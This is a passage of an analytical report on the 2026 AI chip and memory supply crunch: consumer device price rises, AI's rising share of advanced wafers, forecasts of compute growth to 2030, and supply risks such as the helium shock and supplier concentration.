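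Because cheap phones are disappearing, the average price overstates how much the price of any given phone has risen. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) gives an average of $586 for 2026, 28.7 per cent more than in 2025, and a forecast of $682 for 2027. From 2025 to 2027, shipments of phones under $200 fall from 533 million to about 180 million. If those phones sold for $130 on average in 2025, all other phones averaged about $690. If neither average changed and makers sold fewer cheap phones, the overall average would still rise from $455 to about $584, which is more than half of the increase forecast by 2027. That is an upper estimate, since some phones leave the cheap group only because their price has passed $200.

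### Consoles, laptops and game cards

Games hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages, but in 2026 it became more expensive.

| Product, US price | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5, April 2026 | $550 | $650 | 18% |
| PlayStation 5 Pro, April 2026 | $750 | $900 | 20% |
| Nintendo Switch 2, September 2026 | $450 | $500 | 11% |
| Microsoft Xbox, year to November 2026 | about $450 | $600 | 33% |
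| GeForce RTX 5090, January 2025 to November 2026 | $2,000 | about $4,900 | 146% |

The memory shortage did not cause all of Sony's price increases. Sony had already raised the PlayStation 5 to $549.99 in August 2025 (PlayStation Blog, *PlayStation 5 price changes in the U.S*, 2025), before the shortage began. In its notice of the 2026 increase, Sony cited only pressures in the global economy. Fortune (2026) mentions American tariffs as part of the background, but Sony also raised prices in Britain, Europe and Japan, where buyers don't pay those tariffs.

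Jiji Press' *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* reports that Nintendo blamed memory prices for the increase in Japan and expected to sell 16.5 million consoles in the financial year, 16.9 per cent fewer than in the previous one. Nintendo's forecast included about 100 billion yen of extra costs from components and tariffs combined, according to Engadget's *Nintendo is raising Switch 2 prices as chip crisis bites*. That is about 6,000 yen, or nearly $40, for each console it expected to sell. These costs could account for most of the $50 price rise in the United States, but only part of them comes from memory.

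Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, depending on the model, and cited memory as the reason. Other companies lowered the specifications of their devices. Motorola's newest Edge phone, for example, has half the storage of its predecessor and costs $50 more. IDC expected the average PC to cost 34.8 per cent more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The cost of memory explains much less of the rise in game-card prices. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes (256 gigabits) of memory, which would cost $768 at $3 a gigabit, September's contract price for a common type of DRAM. Even if the memory had been free at launch, that $768 would explain only about a quarter of the $2,900 increase. Graphics memory costs more than ordinary DRAM, but it would have to cost almost four times as much to explain the whole increase. Most of the rise probably reflects a shortage of the cards themselves,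 which lets sellers charge as much as the keenest buyers will pay. Some of those buyers want the cards for AI. University groups and people who run models at home pay more because of a shortage that larger AI buyers helped to cause.

### When AI was a minor buyer

Cryptocurrency mining caused the first big GPU shortage after researchers adopted GPUs for AI. Miners earn coins by running a simple calculation over and over. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a calculation that depended on fast memory, so gaming GPUs suited it well. As Ethereum's price rose in 2017, miners bought these GPUs in bulk, and by early 2018 a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti with a list price of $699 often cost more than $1,000.

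The cryptocurrency-mining boom collapsed later in 2018 and left shops with unsold mid-range graphics cards. Nvidia told investors in November that clearing them would take one or two quarters. In the quarter that ended in January 2019, its gaming revenue was $954 million, 45 per cent less than a year earlier, while its data-centre revenue rose by 12 per cent to $679 million. In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had not properly disclosed the effect of mining on its gaming sales.

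AI users who bought game cards paid the same inflated prices as gamers. Companies that bought data-centre GPUs were largely protected, because miners had little use for GPUs that cost many times as much per unit of mining speed. In December 2017 Nvidia also changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce game cards to forbid use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining. This gave AI companies with racks of game cards a reason to buy more expensive hardware, whether or not the cards were scarce.

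A second mining boom began in 2020, as people stuck at home during the pandemic were buying more gaming hardware. The GeForce RTX 3080 went on sale for $699 and often resold for more than twice that in 2021. Nvidia halved the mining speed of some new gaming cards and sold separate cards to miners. The miners' cards brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022. The boom ended in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

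This time the factories were separate too, with Samsung making the processors for Nvidia's game cards and TSMC making the A100, the main data-centre GPU. Miners could therefore buy up the game cards without taking wafers from A100 production. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 58 per cent in that financial year, which suggests large AI buyers were not badly short of GPUs. Researchers who relied on game cards again had to pay more or wait, though how long they waited is unclear.

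The car chip shortage began when the pandemic closed car factories in spring 2020 and carmakers cut their chip orders. Makers of PCs and other electronics took the capacity. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the foundries were full. Car chips had brought in only about 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, so carmakers had little influence when they tried to regain capacity. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage.

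AI users hardly competed for the scarce chips. Most of these were simple controllers and power chips made on nodes of 40 nanometres or older, while the A100 used TSMC's much newer N7. The shortage affected data centres indirectly, through the small parts that all electronics need. Nvidia, for instance, said limited supply held back its sales of networking equipment. Some AI buyers therefore waited longer for complete systems even though there was no shortage of wafers for their GPUs.

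### Why capacity can't always move

The car shortage lasted so long partly because foundries couldn't make old, simple chips on their newest production lines without redesigning the chips. AI buyers face the same obstacle in 2026. Most of the lost phone sales were of cheap models, whose processors usually come from older nodes than N3. iPhones use N3, and their sales have held up. TSMC's phone revenue barely changed in the year to the third quarter, although worldwide phone shipments fell by 22 per cent. The fall in shipments has therefore probably freed far fewer N3 wafers than its size suggests. AI buyers can still use N5-family wafers, because Nvidia makes Blackwell on that family, but no leading AI chip uses the older nodes common in budget phones.

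Even when phone chips and GPUs use the same process node, switching capacity between them takes time. A wafer that already carries a phone design can't become a GPU, so TSMC can reassign only wafers it hasn't started. A phone order cancelled in December would add GPUs in spring at the earliest, about 16 weeks later. Phone makers that lose their N3 wafers can keep selling older models or move to N2, but a new design takes a year or longer.

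Memory makers need extra equipment to turn DRAM into HBM, because each layer of a stack needs vertical connections through it. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia wants about 11 gigabits a second through each connection of the newest HBM, and manufacturers struggle to make enough stacks that reach this speed. In March 2026, Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung in doing so. Some wafers that move from phones to HBM will therefore produce stacks that Nvidia won't accept for Rubin. The stacks it does accept still need CoWoS packaging, which phone packaging lines can't provide.

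Supply contracts limit how much memory is left for other buyers. By December 2026, supply agreements and AI orders covered about half of the available DRAM and flash memory capacity, according to IDC, and some agreements run until 2030 or 2031. Samsung had sold almost 80 per cent of its 2027 memory output, according to a KB Securities estimate cited by Engadget. An AI company without such an agreement can't easily take committed memory from a phone maker or another AI company, so it has to compete for the rest with Apacer, Framework and other buyers still looking for supply.

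## Did sharing supply speed AI up, and what happens when little is left to take over?

AI chip designers have grown faster than the factories that supply them, partly by taking over wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. They can't outgrow the factories this way indefinitely, because AI's share of the wafers can't exceed 100 per cent.

### Three sources of growth

The computing power of the AI chips made in a year is

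new AI compute = wafers made × AI's share of them × compute per wafer.

"Wafers" here means those from the N3 and N5 families, the advanced nodes that AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips added must also have grown about 1.6-fold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues that found the same split between chip performance and chip numbers in the largest AI supercomputers.

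Newer AI chips are faster partly because they are bigger, so compute per wafer has grown more slowly than compute per chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that Nvidia's Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 but contain 2.4 times as much silicon. The same area of silicon would therefore provide 2.5 times as much compute after three years, an increase of 1.35 times a year.

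The amount of silicon going into AI chips must therefore have grown about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35). TSMC's packaging capacity provides a rough check on this figure, since most AI chips pass through its packaging lines. Taipei Times (2026) reports that TSMC is expanding its CoWoS packaging capacity by 90 per cent a year between 2022 and 2027, which is also 1.9-fold.

Dean put the growth of advanced wafer production at about 15 per cent a year. The rest of the growth in silicon for AI has to come from AI taking a larger share of that production.

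| Source of growth | Per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per wafer | 1.35-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Advanced wafers made | 1.15-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AI's share of the wafers | 1.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| New AI compute | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |

On these figures, the rising share contributed more than the other two sources. If wafer production grew faster than 15 per cent a year, the share contributed somewhat less.

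Direct estimates of the share suggest an even larger effect. Dean thought AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's N3 and N5 production in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 12 per cent, and the rough conversion of SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 gave about 30 per cent. That would be a tenfold rise in three years, but the 2026 figure also counts the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI data centres, and some of those wafers will become chips that customers receive only in 2027. Dean also cites reports that these production lines sometimes ran at only 70 per cent of capacity, so some of the early growth used wafers that no other customer wanted.

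### How much time did sharing save?

If AI's share had stayed at its 2023 level, new AI compute would have grown about 1.55-fold a year (1.35 × 1.15). After three years, it would have been less than a quarter of its actual level, and at the slower pace it would have taken about three more years to reach that level.

The delay would probably have been shorter than three years, because AI companies would have paid for more factories. But thirty per cent of the world's advanced wafers is about 1.3 million a year, compared with at most 100,000 in 2023. New factories would have had to make about 100,000 more wafers a month to supply the difference, which is more than half of what TSMC can now make on N3. TSMC needs years to build that much capacity, and in 2023 it had little reason to expect such demand. A delay of one to three years therefore seems likely.

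Sharing wafers didn't ease the shortages of HBM and packaging in 2024 and 2025, but without shared factories, AI chip designers would have run short of wafers too.

### How much is left to take over?

AI's share can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by its present value. The last column of the table shows how long it could keep growing 1.6-fold a year before reaching that limit.

| AI's share | Wafers counted | Largest possible gain | Time until AI has all of them |
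|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | N3 and N5, 2025 | 8.3-fold | 4.4 years |
| About 30% | N3 and N5, 2026 | 3.3-fold | 2.5 years |
| Just under 60% | N3, 2026 | 1.7-fold | 1 year |
| 86% (forecast) | N3, 2027 | 1.2-fold | 4 months |

AI can make an eightfold gain only once, and at the recent rate, AI compute would grow that much in little more than two years. The true ceiling for 2025 was slightly lower, because Epoch AI leaves out smaller AI chip designers such as Meta and Microsoft.

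The 3.3-fold figure for the N3 and N2 families together is a better guide to the next few years than the 1.7-fold figure for N3 alone, which makes the limit look closer than it is. After phone makers move to N2, AI designers can try to outbid them for wafers there, as they did on N3.

AI is unlikely to get every wafer, though. TSMC expects AI and high-performance computing to make up 55 per cent of worldwide chip sales in 2030, phones 20 per cent and cars 10 per cent, according to Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). These are shares of revenue, and AI's share of advanced wafers could be higher, since most car chips use older nodes. But the forecast suggests that TSMC plans to keep a large business in phone chips.

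Extra wafers also help only if the supply of memory and packaging grows with them. AI designers already buy nearly all HBM and most CoWoS capacity, so they can't gain much by increasing their share of either. Memory makers could still switch more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. If HBM takes about 22 per cent of DRAM wafers, as the figures for 2026 imply, switching all the rest would raise HBM output about 4.5-fold. The practical limit is much lower, because AI servers need ordinary DRAM too.

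### Growth once the share stops rising

When AI's share stops growing, new AI compute can grow only as fast as wafer production multiplied by compute per wafer. The table compares two rates of factory expansion, assuming compute per wafer still grows 1.35-fold a year.

| | Growth in new AI compute | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 100-fold |
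| Wafer production grows 50% a year | 2.0-fold a year | 12 months | 34-fold |
| Wafer production grows 15% a year | 1.55-fold a year | 19 months | 9-fold |

Dean used the slower rate in 2025. The faster one would require an exceptional effort. Taipei Times reports that TSMC plans to expand its N2 capacity by 70 per cent a year up to 2028, but N2 is a new node that started from almost nothing. The chip industry as a whole is growing far more slowly. Deloitte puts the rise in shipments of all silicon wafers at 5.4 per cent in 2025, a year in which it expected chip revenue to rise by 22 per cent.

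Users would notice the slowdown only gradually, because old chips keep working. If sales follow the recent trend, companies will have bought AI chips equal to about 53 million H100s by the end of 2026, including 33 million that year. If growth in annual production then dropped immediately to 1.55-fold, the total would still almost double in 2027, to 104 million, and grow by about three-quarters in 2028.

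Compute per wafer may also grow more slowly than in the past. Part of the past growth came from using less precise numbers, as AI developers went from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go lower. If compute per wafer grew only 1.2-fold a year, new AI compute would grow 1.8-fold a year with fast factory expansion and 1.4-fold with slow expansion.

### Shulman's argument about existing factories

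The researcher Carl Shulman foresaw much of this in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He estimated that Nvidia had accounted for less than 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2021, mostly for games and other non-AI uses. TSMC could therefore make more than ten times as many AI chips in its existing factories if AI companies would pay for them.

Shulman expected them to pay because of what AI could earn. He imagined a future chip that does the work of a top software engineer around the clock. It might cost tens of thousands of dollars and bring in close to $10 million a year. Its owner could outbid any phone maker and pay ten times the normal price to have new factories built faster.

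He thought that redirecting existing factories, together with better chips and the AI chips already in data centres, could support a $100 billion training run, but that a trillion-dollar run would need more factories. He called this rapid shift of resources into AI "a one-time thing". If it did not produce AI that could do most human work, later progress would depend on growth in the economy and the population, which would be slower. He therefore thought such AI was much more likely to arrive within about ten years than in any later decade.

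The first part of the argument has held up well. Within three years, AI's wafer share rose by roughly the factor he described. But he said less about HBM and packaging, which AI companies couldn't take from anyone else. TSMC has also chosen to ration its wafers instead of selling them all to the highest bidder, so being able to pay hasn't been enough.

Shulman also considered what would happen if chips stopped improving. Factories now earn most of their profit in their first few years, before newer ones overtake them. Without newer nodes, they could make the same leading chips for decades, and the cost of research would become a tiny part of the price. He thought this might make computing about ten times cheaper, leaving electricity as the main cost. AI compute could then keep growing, but only as fast as companies built factories and power plants.

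### Davidson's limits on AI's share

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes a similar idea in its mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, which uses figures from around 2022, governments and companies at some point "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI. From then on, they make chips as fast as they can, and money is no longer the limit.

To estimate how fast that would be, Davidson looked at several loose comparisons. TSMC's revenue had grown by between 15 and 34 per cent a year. Countries fighting in the Second World War mostly increased munitions output by 22 to 57 per cent a year, but they could convert existing factories, and chips are harder to make. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so if each existing factory helped to set up one more, the number would double in that time. He settled on chip production growing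 by about 25 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 11 to 49 per cent. (He used continuous growth rates, which are slightly lower than these yearly ones.)

AI chip sales were already growing faster than that. Davidson thought this was probably because AI chips were displacing other chips, and he expected sales growth to slow once they made up most of the industry's output.

His model also caps a single training run at about 10 per cent of what all the world's chips could compute in a year, equivalent to using 30 per cent of them for four months. In 2022 the largest known run was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than this cap. Spending on the largest run could therefore grow about 2.6-fold a year at first, while companies concentrated existing chips on it, and about 1.25-fold a year after they reached the cap.

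Much of that room was still left at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and at full speed they could do about 10³⁰ operations in a year. Ten per cent of that is 200 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. This reserve is separate from the wafers that phone makers still use. AI companies could draw on it by doing less other work on the chips they already have.

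Davidson pointed out that AI might improve dangerously fast if one company suddenly used most of the world's AI chips for a single training run, and that scaling up training runs early leaves less room for such a jump later. The same applies to wafers. By 2026 the AI industry had already taken many of the wafers that it might otherwise have taken all at once later, when it was more capable.

The model's main estimate, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work to being able to do all of it. Nobody can check that yet, but one of the model's assumptions is already out of date. Davidson expected the AI chip market to grow 15-fold by 2030, from roughly $20 billion a year to roughly $300 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was $334 billion in the four quarters to October 2026. Higher prices account for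 some of that, but AI companies have raised their spending much sooner than he assumed.

### How the AI 2027 forecast compares with 2026

Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates because both are in H100-equivalents, and the H100 speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* matches Dean's. The last column assumes that sales after 2025 keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

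| Total by the end of | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate and trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100s | About 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | About 135 million |

Dean's forecast of chip production was close for 2025 but looks too low for 2026. After allowing for manufacturing difficulties, he expected packaging and HBM to limit growth to 1.65-fold a year. TSMC has expanded packaging faster than that.

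Dean wrongly thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production within three years, because he expected AI to need no more than about 40 per cent of N3 and N5 capacity by 2027. That percentage may turn out to be right, but he counted the two families as a single supply. The leading AI chips moved to N3 together, which made N3 wafers one of the biggest limits on AI by March 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. Dean did expect wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

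His estimate of electricity use was also low. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts their capacity then at about 30 gigawatts. Construction has remained fast. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite tracking, that the capacity of data centres built specially for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth of at least 2.1-fold a year.

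### The latest forecasts to 2030

In 2025 the *AI 2027* group expected AI data centres to reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. It has since lowered that figure to 300 gigawatts, according to a draft of the European forecast, also called *Compute Forecast*. Europe 2031 extends this to about 370 gigawatts in 2031 and expects yearly growth in power to fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by then. Computing per watt has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. If that continues, 1.25-fold growth in power would mean about 1.75-fold growth in compute.

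Europe 2031 expects the slowdown to come mainly from the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It assumes there will be around 700 of them by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could supply 780–870 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2031. The paper forecasts about 340 gigawatts of new data centres over that period, which would take roughly 40 per cent of the machines' total capacity.

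Enverus, an energy research firm, expects AI to take much less. It estimates that AI accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of the work done by EUV machines in 2025, and expects about 30 per cent by 2030. It expects AI chip production to grow mainly because chipmakers add machines, with little capacity shifted from other products. Its central forecast is that the AI chips made in 2030 will need 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35. Europe 2031's figures imply more than 70 gigawatts of new capacity in 2031.

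Part of this gap may come from counting different things, since a data centre also needs power for cooling and other equipment. The forecasters also disagree about how much existing capacity AI will take over, and events in 2026 support the higher estimate. AI already uses about 30 per cent of N3 and N5 wafers, on the rough estimate above, and TSMC is giving AI customers priority. The comparison isn't exact, because memory makers use EUV machines too.

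Epoch AI's forecasts concern individual models more than total supply. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. That would be 1 to 5 per cent of the 300 gigawatts in the *AI 2027* group's latest forecast. This share is lower than the 30 per cent that Davidson thought a single run might use for a few months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Slower chip growth would therefore still allow many more models of today's largest size.

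### How much would slower chip growth slow AI?

AI also improves because developers find better algorithms, which get the same result with less computation. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, combine the two in one measure:

effective compute = compute × quality of algorithms.

In 2023 Shulman worked with a doubling time of about eight months for algorithms, or 2.8-fold a year. Together with 2.5-fold growth in compute, effective compute grows about 7-fold a year. If AI's abilities rise by a similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by ten, the speed of progress is

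speed = ln(growth in compute) + ln(growth in algorithm quality).

The next table shows how far this speed would fall after AI's wafer share stopped rising. In one case, algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year. In the other, their improvement slows in proportion to compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

| Growth in wafer production | Speed if algorithms keep their pace | Speed if algorithms slow with compute |
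|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 89% of today's | 76% of today's |
| 15% a year | 75% of today's | 48% of today's |

If factories expand slowly, progress that would take five years at today's speed would instead take between six and a half and ten and a half years. AI would keep improving in every case. The length of the delay depends as much on how closely algorithmic progress is tied to compute as on how fast factories expand.

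The leading companies could put off the slowdown by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, at most a quarter of the total in operation. Dean expected the leading company's share to grow about 1.5-fold a year, to between 15 and 20 per cent by the end of 2027. That would keep its compute growing fast for a while even if growth in total supply slowed, leaving less for everyone else. Like AI's takeover of wafers from phones, this can't continue for long.

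Longer training runs could help too, but they also have a limit. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI finding that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, each run would soon take years, and its chips and methods would be out of date before it finished.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Shulman thinks better algorithms could improve AI a lot without more chips. A better chip design only affects chips made after it, usually months later, whereas a better algorithm can improve the output of every chip already in use. If AI systems take over much of the research, they could find such algorithms faster, which would make them better researchers, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Shulman suggested that the doubling time for algorithms might fall from eight months to four, then two, until the software came close to the best that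 the hardware allowed.

Others expect compute and other inputs to hold this process back. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped run Epoch AI, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Engines became far more powerful, but many other changes mattered as much. Testing a new idea in AI research requires training models, so a million AI researchers sharing one small cluster of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

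The crux is how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Suppose research output starts at 1, with one unit of researchers (L) and one unit of compute (K). If each is a poor replacement for the other, output might be

2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K).

A hundred times as many researchers with the same compute would then raise output to only 1.98, and no number of researchers could raise it above 2. If researchers and compute can replace each other more easily, output might be √(L × K), and the same increase in researchers would raise it tenfold. Davidson's model has a similar limit for the whole economy: unlimited AI labour raises total output only about fourfold if technology and physical equipment are held fixed.

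AI companies' spending is weak evidence that computing can replace other inputs, such as staff, fairly easily. In 2023 Shulman thought that a company such as DeepMind still spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments. By January 2026 Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown was available. Computing became much cheaper over this period. When something gets cheaper and people spend a larger share of their budget on it, they are usually using it in place of other things. But these figures include computing for customers as well as research, and companies may have bought more chips simply because larger models worked better.

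Demand for AI compute was still high in March 2026. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud provider they knew for a cluster and found none available. They also reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by $6 billion in February alone, and thought it would have grown more with more compute. Better algorithms had not made chips unnecessary, and may have made them more valuable, since a chip can earn more by running a more capable model. High rental prices therefore don't prove that algorithms would stop improving if the chip supply stopped growing.

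Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64 per cent, so the limit would cut its research compute to less than a quarter of its previous level. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, recovering from that cut would take about 19 months. The estimated delay is shorter, which implies that better algorithms and more productive researchers would make up for some of the loss, but not all of it. Larsen and Dean already expect an intelligence explosion, so their forecast won't persuade Besiroglu.

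The date when AI takes over most programming and research may matter more than the exact strength of the link. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their model depends on effective compute, and their expected dates moved slightly earlier in August 2026. If AI takes over most programming and research before about 2029, AI's share of the world's wafers will still be growing. If it takes longer, developers will have to make more of their progress with a chip supply that grows only as fast as factory capacity.

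## Which shocks could cut AI's chip supply?

AI chip production can keep growing only if existing factories run without long interruptions and their owners keep building new ones. A slump in phone sales, a helium shortage, the loss of a supplier that can't be replaced quickly, or a fall in AI spending could each disrupt production or construction, but at very different speeds.

### A lasting slump in phones and PCs

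A slump in phone sales would at first give AI companies more chips, within about four months if there was enough memory and packaging. The 2026 fall in phone sales freed few wafers suitable for AI chips because it mostly affected cheap models, so a slump would have to reduce sales of expensive phones to help much.

If TSMC lost its phone-chip sales, the harm would come years later, on nodes it has not finished developing. The lost revenue would be the smaller part of that harm. Phone chips brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that disappeared, research spending equal to 6.5 per cent of TSMC's present revenue would take about 8.2 per cent of what was left.

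Losing phone makers' early orders would matter more, because their small chips help TSMC find faults before large AI chips arrive. Kundojjala and colleagues report yields of more than 80 per cent on TSMC's N3, where Apple filled over 70 per cent of capacity, and of 30 to 40 per cent on Samsung's rival process. Apple's orders can't explain the whole gap, since Samsung was also introducing a new type of transistor. Starting a node is expensive even with phone makers' orders. Toyo Keizai reports that TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of the early costs of N2. The fall is equivalent to about $600 million of gross profit for the quarter.

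A slump that began in 2027 would come too late to stop N2. TSMC expects to more than double the N2 family's capacity that year, as 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports. A14 is more exposed because test production is due in 2027 and volume production in 2028. However, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, according to 张, so losing some phone orders would probably delay A14 or make it more expensive rather than prevent it.

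### Helium and other by-products

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during etching and have no good substitute for it. Energy companies separate helium from natural gas, which contains small amounts of it. The supply therefore depends mainly on how much gas they produce, and they wouldn't double their drilling if chipmakers doubled their use of helium.

Qatar produces about 30 per cent of the world's helium, all of it at the Ras Laffan gas complex. Iranian drone strikes shut the complex on 2 March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments out of the Gulf. South Korea bought 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 per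 cent, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

Chipmakers seemed to have little time, because liquid helium boils off after about 45 days in its transport containers and so can't be kept in them as a long-term reserve. The consultant Phil Kornbluth warned in March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, distributors might have to move their containers to other sources and check new suppliers, which could take months. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that the American gas supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half its usual helium, at a surcharge.

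The helium shock had almost no measured effect on chip production. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru found in June that the spot price had more than doubled but chip factories had kept running. Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist who had heard of no plant closures. However, it also reported that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, was restricting its supplies.

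Moody's estimated helium supply in 2025 at 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million, according to SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others* (2026).

| Helium, million cubic metres a year | |
|---|---|
| Supply in 2025 | 184 |
| Supply without Qatar | about 129 |
| Demand in 2025 | 170 |
| Shortfall without Qatar | about 41 |
| Chipmakers' use, at a quarter of demand | about 42 |

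The remaining helium supply is three times what chipmakers need. They could get all their helium if all other users, including hospitals and balloon sellers, cut their use by about a third. Underground caverns also held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year, enough to cover the entire shortfall for about a year.

Chipmakers can easily outbid other users because helium is such a small part of their costs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in AI's supply chain, gives the general rule:

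percentage rise in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price.

GlobalFoundries, which makes chips on older nodes, expected the helium shortage to lower its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026). If the company was paying twice its usual price, helium had previously cost it about 0.5 per cent of revenue. Even a tenfold price would lower its margin by only about 4.5 points. Akimitsu concludes that inputs like helium threaten AI through physical shortages rather than high prices.

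Chipmakers could still run short of helium if the disruption lasts. Helium leaks from storage, and its spot price had tripled by October, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, an account of a CBS report. The damage to Ras Laffan is less worrying than the closed strait. In March Qatar said the strikes had cut its annual helium exports by 14 per cent and that repairs could take up to five years. The lost exports amount to about 8 million cubic metres a year, less than the world's surplus in 2025. If the strait reopened fully, supply could therefore roughly match demand long before the repairs were finished.

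Meanwhile, Asian chipmakers have replaced one helium dependence with another, on the United States. 聯合新聞網 reports that the American share of Taiwan's helium and other noble gases rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to nearly 60 per cent in the first half of 2026. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a new weakness. Most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming, and the US government sold its own reserve in 2024.

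A government can also stop exports, regardless of what buyers can pay. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*. The American designation in October gives helium producers better access to federal finance, but new processing plants will take time.

Other inputs have the same weakness. Neon, which chipmakers use in lithography lasers, comes mostly from plants that separate air to supply steelworks with oxygen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a neon shortage in 2022, and South Korea then looked for new suppliers and began to develop its own production. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore processing, and China makes about 99 per cent of the basic grade. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States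 in 2024. AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would mainly affect the power and optical parts around them.

### Taiwan, three memory makers and one lithography supplier

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Three companies with 57, 22 and 21 per cent of a market, for example, score 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by that score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, in this case 2.4. American competition authorities consider a market that scores above 1,800 highly concentrated.

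| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS-type packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

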